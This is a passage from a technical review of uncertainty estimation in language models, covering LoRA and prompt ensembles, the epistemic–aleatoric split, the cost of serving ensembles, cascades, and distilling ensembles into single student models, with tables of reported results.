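In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) tracked entropy and disagreement as adapters learned a task. They started from the pretrained Mistral-7b, without preference tuning, and trained groups of five adapters for ten passes over one of three multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA has 9,741 training questions, while the science and social science parts of MMLU have only 430 and 397.

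On CommonsenseQA, the ensemble's loss on new questions was lowest after three passes. After that, accuracy held roughly steady, but the adapters became more confident in their wrong answers and ECE rose. They were often confident in different wrong answers, so they disagreed more, and the loss of their five-adapter average rose much less than a single adapter's. On the two small MMLU sets, five adapters performed about as well as one, because they overfitted before learning much that generalised.

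Balabanov and Linander also gave MMLU questions to the adapters trained on CommonsenseQA. After three training passes, many of the wrong answers to science questions had high entropy but low disagreement, so the adapters were all unsure in the same way. By the sixth pass, disagreement had risen more on the wrong science answers than on the right ones. On social science questions, entropy fell as the ensemble became confident in wrong answers.

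The standard split labels the undecided science answers aleatoric, although exam questions have definite answers. Balabanov and Linander accept this label when a model's architecture prevents it from learning the answer, and give the square root of 123456789 as an example. But a better model, or one with a calculator, could answer it. If epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what a model could in principle learn, these answers have epistemic uncertainty that disagreement doesn't measure.

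Adapters trained on the science questions disagreed more about new science questions than about social science or everyday reasoning questions, so disagreement doesn't simply measure how unfamiliar a question is. Balabanov and Linander suggest that the science questions were too hard for the model to learn from the training examples.

### Disagreement in larger networks

Disagreement can also shrink because of averaging inside the members. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows this by dividing a large ensemble into groups, averaging the predictions within each group, and treating the groups as members. The full ensemble's disagreement splits exactly:

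all disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As groups of networks grow, their averages approach the same overall average, so disagreement between groups goes to zero. If the networks are independent, the averages of groups of ten have a tenth of the variance of single networks' predictions. Someone who compared only the groups would conclude that little epistemic uncertainty remained, although the individual networks disagree as much as before.

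Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 classifiers trained to recognise objects in photographs into groups and varying the group size. With larger groups, disagreement between the groups about photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen, fell sharply. It also became slightly less useful for identifying those photographs as unfamiliar.

Kirsch suggests that one reason large networks disagree less may be that a single wide network already averages many internal components, much as an ensemble averages its members. In ensembles of ten small networks trained to read handwritten digits, making the networks wider reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed about the same. Yet the wider ensembles were slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. Disagreement was therefore still useful for ranking images, but a fixed threshold would be misleading because the amount of disagreement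 changes with network width.

To recover the hidden disagreement, Kirsch trained ten masks on one wide digit classifier. Each mask kept a different subset of the weights, and the training rewarded masks that differed from one another while still classifying correctly. The resulting subnetworks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. However, their combined entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy.

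For large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch kept the predictions for different parts of an image separate instead of averaging them inside the network. In the ResNet models, disagreement between these predictions helped identify images the model classified badly, but calibration error was higher than in the original models. After temperature scaling, the split models were better calibrated but otherwise mostly performed worse.

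These experiments covered small networks, image classifiers and random forests, but no language models. They also don't prove that internal averaging causes the collapse. A developer comparing language models of different sizes should still be careful about treating lower disagreement in the larger one as evidence of greater knowledge.

### Whether two categories are enough

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner who has concluded that the chance of "yes" is either 0% or 100%. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to its minimum if it means the number of possibilities left, because only two remain.

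*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) makes a related objection, that mutual information measures divergence rather than ignorance. Mutual information is 1 bit for the learner with two possibilities, but only 0.28 bits for a learner who has ruled out nothing and considers every probability between 0% and 100% equally plausible.

The two estimates may also be largely redundant. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of many uncertainty methods on image classification in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The two were also about equally good at predicting disagreement between human annotators, supposedly the speciality of aleatoric estimates, and at detecting unfamiliar images, supposedly that of epistemic estimates.

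The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is harder to draw in conversation. A user might ask a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. The question doesn't specify one, so the chatbot's uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know, it becomes irreducible again. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the labels depend on which uncertainties someone intends to reduce, and Ou and colleagues likewise call the two categories too crude for language models.

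One reply is to state what information the model has. Vashurin and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty relative to a particular input, then measure how much uncertainty a clarification would remove. This makes the split consistent, but someone still has to decide which clarifications to consider. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that, if researchers define the two terms, they remain useful in training, for example when choosing which examples to label.

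In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) separate uncertainty into input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness. They vary one factor at a time, group the answers by meaning and calculate the entropy. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers. The paper doesn't specify whether the starting models were base or chat versions.

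| What varies | Trivia, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, Gemma 3 27B | Maths, Llama 3 8B | Maths, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases ("ambiguity") | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Five adapters ("knowledge gaps") | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| Five random samples ("decoding") | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

The adapters did not help find wrong trivia answers, but the models may still have had knowledge gaps. Taparia and colleagues trained each adapter for only one pass over the data and changed only the random seed, so the adapters may have nearly always given the same answer. The mathematics results are hard to interpret because the paper describes two different ways of marking answers correct.

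The label "ambiguity" is also doubtful, since the paraphrases were supposed to preserve the meaning. BayesPE treats the same kind of variation as epistemic. Differing answers to equivalent paraphrases show that the model is sensitive to wording, which a user can't fix by explaining what they meant. If the question is ambiguous, different wordings may instead prompt different readings, but the entropy is the same in both cases.

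The content of a model's answers can help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers from a chat model and had a second model diagnose why they differed. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the first model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. Both names are correct for part of the year, so the disagreement points to an ambiguous question rather than missing knowledge.

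To test the diagnoses, Nan and colleagues clarified AmbigQA questions on which the answers varied widely. Llama 3 8B's entropy fell by 37% where the diagnosis was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the reductions were 42% and 30%. Clarification helped more where the diagnosis was ambiguity, as it should if the diagnoses are right, but the reductions were still about two-thirds as large where the diagnosis was missing knowledge.

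For physics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the second model identified the missing knowledge and a web search supplied a passage about it. On the questions where GPT-4o's answers had varied widely, its accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. Nan and colleagues found that many of the remaining errors came from faulty logic or calculation, which background facts don't correct.

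### Low disagreement in a preference-tuned model

Low disagreement shows that an answer doesn't depend much on whatever the ensemble varied. If five adapters trained with different seeds produce the same answer, it probably doesn't depend on the seed. If five paraphrases of a prompt produce the same answer, it probably doesn't depend on the exact wording. The answer can still be wrong. Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, but the reference answer was *The Kentuckian*. When Taparia and colleagues selected trivia questions with low entropy across both paraphrases and repeated samples, 17% of the answers were wrong. Nan and colleagues' method would not examine such answers, because it diagnoses only questions with high entropy.

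Preference tuning can also distort the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. For example, if its only effect on two ensemble members were to multiply their logits by 11.3, a probability of 60% would become 99%.

| Probabilities for "yes" | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40%, before | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 99% and 1%, after | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
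| 60% and 60%, before | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 99% and 99%, after | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the members lean in opposite directions, sharpening turns almost all of the apparent aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, even though neither member's knowledge has changed. When they lean the same way, sharpening removes nearly all the uncertainty, while their disagreement stays at zero. Low disagreement in a tuned ensemble may therefore reflect a weak shared preference that tuning has exaggerated.

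Fitting a temperature on labelled data before calculating the split can undo sharpening that is uniform across questions.

Low disagreement doesn't show that the question was clear either. A tuned model that always interprets "this country" as the US will name the same president under every paraphrase and with every adapter. Only a clarification that mentions another country would reveal this. Vashurin and colleagues similarly point out that methods using one fixed model estimate epistemic uncertainty as zero because they cannot represent it.

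None of these experiments measured the split in the same model before and after preference tuning, so the size of the distortion in practice is unknown.

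## What an ensemble costs at inference

An ensemble of M members makes M predictions for every question, but it doesn't always need M times the compute and memory of one model. Members can share some of the computation for processing the prompt, and members built on one base model can share the memory that holds its weights. Each member still has to generate its own answer, which takes most of the compute when answers are long.

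### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It stores the results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid processing the earlier text again.

Serving software saves time by batching, or running several requests together on one processor. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that batching speeds up generating text much more than processing prompts. Processing a single prompt already keeps the processor fully busy, so processing 32 takes about 32 times as long. Generating text for one request leaves much of the processor idle, so increasing the batch from one request to 32 lengthened each generation step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 milliseconds for long ones.

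Ten ensemble members can generate their answers on an otherwise idle processor in little more time than one would need. On a busy server, the extra members take up places in the batch that other users' requests would have filled. If all the members run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest to finish.

The caches also take up memory. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, measured a 940 MB cache for an 8,192-token prompt on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 3.5 GB of weights. Ten members with separate caches would need 9.4 GB of cache memory.

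### Sharing the beginning of a prompt

If two prompts begin with the same text, the software can read that text once and reuse its cache. Reuse has to stop at the first difference, because the cached values for each token depend on the tokens before it. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes how vLLM, a widely used serving engine, splits the prompt into blocks and gives each one a code computed from its tokens, the previous block's code and the adapter in use. Changing one word changes the code of its block and of every later block, so the engine has to read all of those blocks again.

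The order of the prompt therefore affects how many tokens the model processes. Suppose an ensemble uses ten wordings of a 200-token instruction about an 1,800-token document. The model processes 1,800 + 10 × 200 = 3,800 tokens if the document comes first, and 10 × (200 + 1,800) = 20,000 if the instruction comes first. Moving the instruction can also change the answers, so a developer should check accuracy afterwards.

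| What the members vary | Reading | Writing | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated samples) | Once | M times | One model |
| Instruction at the end | Document once, instruction M times | M times | One model |
| Order of examples or options | Once up to the first change, then M times | M times | One model |
| Adapter | M times | M times | One model and M adapters |
| Model | M times | M times | M models |

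### Serving many adapters

A developer can add an adapter's correction to the base weights in advance. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, but each ensemble member then needs a full copy of the weights. Alternatively, the developer can keep one copy of the base model and compute each adapter's correction separately. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this adds 0.8% to the number of multiplications.

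*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of serving adapters for Llama-7B, a base model, on one A100 processor. The S-LoRA system, which keeps the adapters separate from the base model, handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Merging each adapter into its own copy of the model yielded 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100.

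Each request in that test used one adapter, as it would if every customer had their own. An ensemble of ten adapters needs ten requests per question, so 8 requests per second would answer about 0.8 questions per second.

In the Punica experiments, Llama 2 7B generated 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests all used the same adapter or all used different ones. An early version of vLLM generated 1,140 tokens per second without adapters, so the adapters probably reduced speed by less than a tenth.

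Large numbers of adapters can still slow a server down. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on vLLM with Llama-3.2-3B. Raising the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 lengthened each decoding step from 22 to 49 milliseconds, because the engine set aside processor time for every adapter as if each one served the whole batch. A typical ensemble is near the faster end of that range. LoRazor saves time by switching adapters off partway through an answer, but this could make ensemble members more alike, because they would all finish their answers with the same base model.

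Published speed-ups are hard to compare. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and found reported throughput gains over "vLLM" ranging from a few percent to 57.9-fold, but "vLLM" referred to at least five different setups, including merged copies and a model with no adapters. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang can now both batch requests for different adapters. This mainly helps people who run open models themselves, since OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists fine-tuning as closed to new users.

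Adapters normally can't share a prompt's cache, because each one changes the cached values. Rajput tried reusing the base model's cache across adapters despite this. For a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the delay before the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds, not counting about 417 milliseconds to build the cache once. For ten adapters, the total time to process the prompt would fall from about 4.9 seconds to 0.7. However, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8% with one adapter and by 0.8 points with another trained from a different seed. Rajput did not measure calibration.

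Activated LoRA avoids the mismatch by training adapters that take effect only after a trigger phrase. The cache for everything before the phrase is identical to the base model's, so it can be reused exactly. In the vLLM implementation, this made short adapter responses up to 58 times faster than with ordinary adapters. *LRAgent* (2026) instead shares the base model's cache and stores a small extra cache for each adapter.

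### A worked example with token prices

Commercial providers charge separately for input and output tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026). Anthropic charges $0.10 per million for input tokens reused from a cache, and 1.25 times the normal input price to store them there for five minutes. Morph's *OpenAI API Pricing (2026)* (2026) and Puter's *OpenAI API Pricing* (2026) list the same four rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, although OpenAI stores the cache for longer.

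Suppose every prompt has 2,000 tokens, and all ten members share the first 1,800. A classification needs 10 output tokens, while a reasoning answer needs 10,000. The table gives the price of answering 1,000 questions.

| Task | One member | Ten, no sharing | Ten, shared beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | $4.10 | $41.00 | $11.12 |
| Reasoning answer | $104 | $1,040 | $1,010 |

When the prompts begin with the same text and that text is cached, ten classifications cost 2.7 times as much as one, but ten reasoning answers still cost 9.7 times as much as one. The first request has to store the shared text before the others can reuse it, so sending all ten at once may lose the saving. Anthropic's batch service halves the prices for work that can wait, and developers can combine this discount with caching.

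The classification figures apply only if the model answers immediately. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before giving a label, the classification takes as much compute as the reasoning answer.

### How many members are enough

The earlier formula for error variance implies that an ensemble of M members achieves 1 − 1/M of the variance reduction that an unlimited number would, however correlated their errors are. That is 50% for two members, 80% for five, 90% for ten and 95% for twenty. If the members are interchangeable, the expected improvement in the Brier score follows the same rule, but the improvement in ECE may not.

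Going from five members to ten therefore adds a tenth of the possible gain. In the price example with a shared beginning, the five extra members cost $3.40 per 1,000 classifications or about $503 per 1,000 reasoning answers.

The useful ensemble size varied across the experiments in earlier sections. Calibration generally kept improving up to 20 members for the LLaMA-13b adapters and the OpenVLA paraphrases, but the Brier score for paraphrased science questions was best at about five, and five classifiers with JUCAL usually beat 50 without it. None of these results comes from a model known to be preference-tuned. The results suggest starting with about five members and testing whether more are worth the extra computation.

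Counting votes requires more ensemble members than averaging probabilities. If 70% of all paraphrases would produce the leading answer, the share among five random paraphrases has a standard error of 20 points, compared with 14 points for ten paraphrases and 6 for 50. A vote among five also allows only a few confidence levels, such as 60%, 80% and 100%.

### Other ways to spend the budget

A fitted temperature adds almost no compute to a query. In the experiment with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003, it also cut ECE twice as much as paraphrasing. Its main requirement is labelled data. In *Label with Confidence*, Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024) measured how much data they needed to calibrate a Llama 2 7B model they had fine-tuned to classify products for Amazon. They measured calibration with a variant of ECE, averaged over 12 tasks.

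| Labels per task | Calibration error, best method |
|---|---|
| None, uncalibrated | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.098 |
| 20 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.038 |

Ten labels made calibration worse. The best results with 20 or more labels came from a method that fits separate constants for "yes" and "no". A single temperature fitted on 100 labels lowered the error only to about 0.06. Labels borrowed from other tasks hardly helped on average.

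A developer could also pay for a stronger model. At the October 2026 prices that Morph lists, one call to GPT-6 Astra costs as much as five to GPT-6.1 Sol or 100 to GPT-6 Luna, if every call has the same number of input and output tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated after tuning in all three families they tested, but they didn't compare a large model with an ensemble of small ones at the same cost.

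Sampling several answers to one prompt takes the least compute of any kind of ensemble when the prompt is long, because the model processes the prompt only once. The extra samples may add little information beyond the probability the model assigned to its first answer. Ou and colleagues compared 16 uncertainty methods on small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered without written reasoning. Two methods that compare sampled answers ranked highest over seven measures, followed by the probability of a single answer. On trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two, EigV, had an AUROC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.50, compared with 0.68 and 0.52 for the single answer's probability, so both were severely miscalibrated. Hamidieh and colleagues got better error detection by dividing the same number of answers among different models.

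### Cascades

A cascade saves money by calling further members only when the first member's confidence is low. If 20% of questions go on to nine more members, the average is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 calls per question instead of ten. Those questions take longer, because the extra calls can't start until the first has finished.

Hovsepian and colleagues built a cascade from their Llama model, a fine-tuned Flan-UL2 and Claude Instant, a commercial chat model:

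1. Ask the cheapest model and place its confidence in one of ten ranges.
2. Look up that range in a table that says whether to accept the answer or ask the next model.
3. If a second model answers, use both confidence ranges to decide whether to combine the two answers or ask the third.

They built the table from labelled examples. For each range, the cascade continues only if adding a model would have produced more correct answers. The results below are relative to using Llama alone.

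| Method | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote of all three, uncalibrated | 1.023 | 7 |
| Weighted vote of all three, calibrated | 1.046 | 7 |
| Cascade, uncalibrated | 1.016 | 1.9 |
| Cascade, calibrated | 1.058 | 3.2 |

The calibrated cascade cost less than half as much as voting and had a slightly higher F1 score. That score is optimistic because the researchers chose the confidence cutoffs on the same test splits and reported the best of several setups. A single temperature for all tasks would have kept the order of the confidences, so the cascade could have made the same decisions without it. Calibration probably helped because the researchers fitted it separately for each task, which made confidence comparable between tasks.

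A cascade can't correct a confident wrong answer, because a confident answer doesn't trigger another call. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, a cascade that accepted answers at 95% confidence would have kept all 852 of the final Tülu 3 model's most confident mistakes. Lowering every confidence with a temperature would send correct answers to the other members along with the wrong ones.

Disagreement between two members can be a better reason to call more members than one member's low confidence. In the earlier example, each of the four members always gave its answer 95% confidence, so a cascade based on the first member's confidence would never call another. The table compares this cascade with one that starts with two members and calls the other two only if the first two disagree.

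| Method | Calls per question | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member's confidence | 1 | 69% | 26 |
| Two members, then four | 2.4 | 72% | 18.3 |
| All four members | 4 | 72% | 13.7 |

A cascade that calls two members first, and the others only if those two disagree, gets the ensemble's full gain in accuracy with 60% of the calls, but it corrects less overconfidence. On half of the questions where one member would disagree with the others, the first two agree, so the cascade never calls that member. A developer can check how often this happens by sending the whole ensemble a random sample of the questions on which the first two agreed.

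## Distilling an ensemble into a single model

A cascade saves calls on easy questions, but hard ones still go to several members. Distillation moves the extra work into training. A developer runs the ensemble on a set of training questions and trains one model, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. The student then handles each new question in a single pass.

### Matching the average

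The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Run every member on each training question and store the average probabilities p̄.
2. Run the student, often a new adapter on the same base model, on the same question to get its probabilities q.
3. Adjust the student's weights to reduce −Σₖ p̄(k) ln q(k), averaged over the questions.

This loss is smallest when q equals p̄. It doesn't involve the correct answers, so the questions need no labels.

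Some recent methods for language models instead minimize the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from the student to the teacher. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* that this makes students overconfident, because it rewards them for concentrating on the most likely outputs. If the student matches each member in turn, the loss above leads to the linear pool, while the reverse divergence leads to the logarithmic pool. For the earlier members that gave an answer probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 40%, the student would learn 76% with the loss above and 82% with the reverse divergence.

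A student trained on the members' average prediction can't learn how much they disagreed. Two members that both give "yes" a probability of 50% produce the same target as two that give it 99% and 1%, although the disagreement is zero in the first case and 0.92 bits in the second.

### Learning a distribution over predictions

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, proposed training the student to describe the whole set of members' predictions. For each question, the student outputs a distribution over probability vectors, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ for each answer option. If α₀ is the sum of these parameters, the average probability of option k is αₖ/α₀. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the predictions cluster around this average.

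The student learns the parameters by making the members' actual predictions as likely as possible. The loss for one question is

−(1/M) Σₘ [ln Γ(α₀) − Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) + Σₖ (αₖ − 1) ln pₘ(k)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Disagreement is still total entropy minus average entropy. The total is the entropy of the average probabilities αₖ/α₀, and the average entropy in bits is

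Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1)] / ln 2

where ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. The student can therefore report disagreement after one pass.

| Parameters for "yes" and "no" | Average | Total (bits) | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.24 and 0.24 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

When both members predict 50%, the loss keeps falling as the Dirichlet's parameters grow, so the student's disagreement approaches zero. When they predict 99% and 1%, the last row fits best. Its disagreement is 0.63 bits, well below the true 0.92, because a Dirichlet puts some of its probability between the two members' predictions.

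Malinin and colleagues tested both kinds of student on image classifiers. Each ensemble had 100 networks trained from different random starting weights.

| | One network | Ensemble | Student of average | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 69.6% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100, NLL | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
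| TinyImageNet, accuracy | 58.2% | 63.4% | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| TinyImageNet, ECE | 0.183 | 0.038 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| TinyImageNet, NLL | 2.15 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.83 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average predictions kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but less than a quarter of its improvement in ECE. One likely reason is that it was trained on the same images as the members. Networks disagree less about images they were trained on, so the stored averages were more confident than the ensemble's predictions for new images. The Dirichlet student had a much better ECE than the first student but a worse NLL. The researchers found that it overestimated the spread of the members' predictions on unfamiliar images.

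The Dirichlet student was also harder to train because the members' predictions were often close to 100% for one option, while an untrained Dirichlet puts most of its probability near an even split. The researchers therefore softened both with a high temperature, which they lowered to 1 as training progressed.

Another problem is that when there are thousands of options, the unlikely ones dominate the loss. The loss contains the logarithm of every option's probability, which is −13.8 for an option at one in a million and only −0.7 for one at 50%. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) avoided this by fitting a Dirichlet to the ensemble and then training the student to match it. Their method worked with 1,000 image categories and a translation vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical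 Error Correction* (2020) reports that distribution distillation alone performed poorly at correcting grammar. The best system took its corrections from a student trained on the ensemble's average and its uncertainty from a second student.

### Students of prompt ensembles and adapters

In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk distilled language models for text classification, using Mistral 7B Instruct for both teachers and students. One teacher was BayesPE's weighted ensemble of instructions, and the other was the Bayesian adapter method Laplace-LoRA. Each student was an adapter that output either ordinary softmax probabilities or Dirichlet parameters. The table gives results for the students distilled from BayesPE.

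| Task | ECE, teacher | ECE, softmax | ECE, Dirichlet | NLL, teacher | NLL, softmax | NLL, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.160 | 0.138 | 0.132 |
| SST2 film reviews | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| YouTube comments | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.295 | 0.279 | 0.294 |
| Yahoo question topics | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.042 | 2.173 | 1.780 | 1.385 |

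The students' accuracy was within 0.3 points of the teacher's on the first two tasks and 1.6 to 2.5 points higher on the others. A perfect copy would only match its teacher, so the improvement must come from something else. The loss used no labels, but the researchers did use them to decide when to stop training. On Yahoo, they kept the students from the first pass over the data. Further training might have brought the students closer to the teacher's overconfidence.

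The Dirichlet student's poor ECE on YouTube comments probably reflects underconfidence. The student was right 90% of the time, but its design keeps every parameter above 1, so its confidence on a two-option task can't exceed (α₀ − 1)/α₀. On this task α₀ ranged from 2 to 12, which limited confidence to 80% where α₀ was 5 and to 92% where it was 12. The same design limits the disagreement the student can represent on a two-option task to 0.28 bits, however strongly the ensemble members disagree.

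With Laplace-LoRA as the teacher, ECE was between 0.009 and 0.022 for the teacher and both students on every task. The choice of teacher could matter more than the choice of output. On Yahoo, students of Laplace-LoRA were right 73% of the time, compared with 61% for students of BayesPE, and had an NLL of 0.77 to 0.79. Nemani and colleagues did not compare the students with an adapter trained directly on the labels or with temperature scaling.

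Distillation replaced about 10 to 20 passes per question with one. Total prediction time fell by a factor of 11 to 17 on three tasks and by a factor of 36 on Yahoo. The Yahoo speedup is larger than the reduction in passes, so some of it must come from other differences in how the models ran.

The researchers also tested whether uncertainty could distinguish other text from the Amazon reviews used for training. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

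| Other text | Teacher, total | Softmax, total | Dirichlet, total | Teacher, disagreement | Dirichlet, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Yahoo question topics | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The Dirichlet student detected unfamiliar text best, but the comparison overstates its ability to do so. Yahoo has ten possible answers and Amazon has two, so entropy can differ between them even if the student doesn't recognize unfamiliar text. SST2 uses film reviews, but the task is the same as Amazon's, to classify a review as positive or negative. A model that still classifies film reviews correctly should not be less confident about them.

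### From a Bayesian teacher to one adapter

Using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *Dist²ill*, trained one ordinary adapter to match a teacher, the Bayesian adapter method BLoB. For each training question, they averaged the probabilities from 100 samples of the teacher. The training targets shifted gradually from the correct answers to these averages, which made training more stable. For the four smaller datasets, they doubled the training set with questions paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini, and the teacher supplied the targets for the paraphrases.

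In the table, "BLoB, mean" is a cheap alternative that runs the model once with the average of BLoB's weights.

| Question set | ECE, ordinary adapter | ECE, BLoB, mean | ECE, BLoB, ten samples | ECE, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.170 | 0.154 | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.070 | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.045 |
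| OpenbookQA | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.087 | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.023 |

The student had a lower ECE than its teacher on five of the six sets. This is plausible because the student learned from averages of 100 samples, while the teacher used ten at test time. Zhao and colleagues report that their method had the best ECE on every set, but Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE on the small Winogrande set and BoolQ, as did both BLoB and training-free Bayesianization on ARC-Easy. The student's advantage over the model with mean weights shows that distillation transferred calibration that averaging the weights did not.

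The starting model had no preference tuning, so these results concern overconfidence from fine-tuning. The student also learned only the ensemble's average, so its output can't show how much the ensemble's members disagreed.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the training target has to cover answers that nobody listed in advance. For mathematics, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both chat models, without their long "thinking" mode. Each model served as its own teacher:

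1. Sample several solutions to each training problem and count how often each final answer appears.
2. Keep up to three answers with one solution for each, and assign the remaining probability to "others".
3. Train the model to write these solutions one after another, with a special marker after each.
4. Train a small added network to read the model's internal state at the markers and predict the share of samples that gave each answer.

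The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on 60 harder problems from the AIME competition.

| Method | MATH-500, ECE | MATH-500, tokens | AIME, ECE | AIME, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 0.164 | 754 | 0.833 | 2,320 |
| Several answers with stated probabilities | 0.399 | 452 | 0.875 | 1,351 |
| Dist²ill | 0.090 | 1,013 | 0.402 | 1,917 |
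| Three separate samples | 0.096 | 2,057 | 0.435 | 7,694 |
| 100 separate samples | 0.032 | not given | 0.195 | not given |

Dist²ill was about as well calibrated as three separate samples and generated at most half as many tokens. The baseline in the first row is weak because it assigns 100% confidence to every answer. On AIME, even Dist²ill was badly miscalibrated.

The method also reduced accuracy on MATH-500. At least one of Dist²ill's answers was right on 79.8% of the problems, while a single ordinary answer was right on 83.6%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 82.8% and 84.6%. Asking for several different solutions in one response may make the model's first attempt worse.

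The quality of the targets also limits how well calibrated the student can be. Zhao and colleagues found that agreement among 100 samples had an ECE below 0.10 for six of eight models on 10,000 mathematics problems. For Gemma 3 1B it was 0.25, so a student that copied this model perfectly would still be miscalibrated. According to their implementation notes, they sampled only three solutions per problem when training the Qwen students, so each target is a rough estimate.

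### Recent work on distilling disagreement

Another way to preserve disagreement is to train several small students instead of one. Park and colleagues made three versions of the preference-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding random noise to its weights, then estimated their disagreement with models of 3 billion parameters. Training the small models on separate parts of the data kept them from becoming too similar. An additional student learned the average of the noisy teachers. The estimate adds the small models' disagreement with one another to the divergence of their average from that student:

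(1/K) Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ q̄) + KL(q̄ ‖ p̄)

Here qᵢ is the prediction of small model i, q̄ is the average of all K predictions, and p̄ is the additional student's prediction. On school mathematics problems, the error in estimating disagreement was up to 37% lower than with other methods. But the teachers differed only by random noise, so the result doesn't show whether small models can reproduce disagreement between separately trained teachers.

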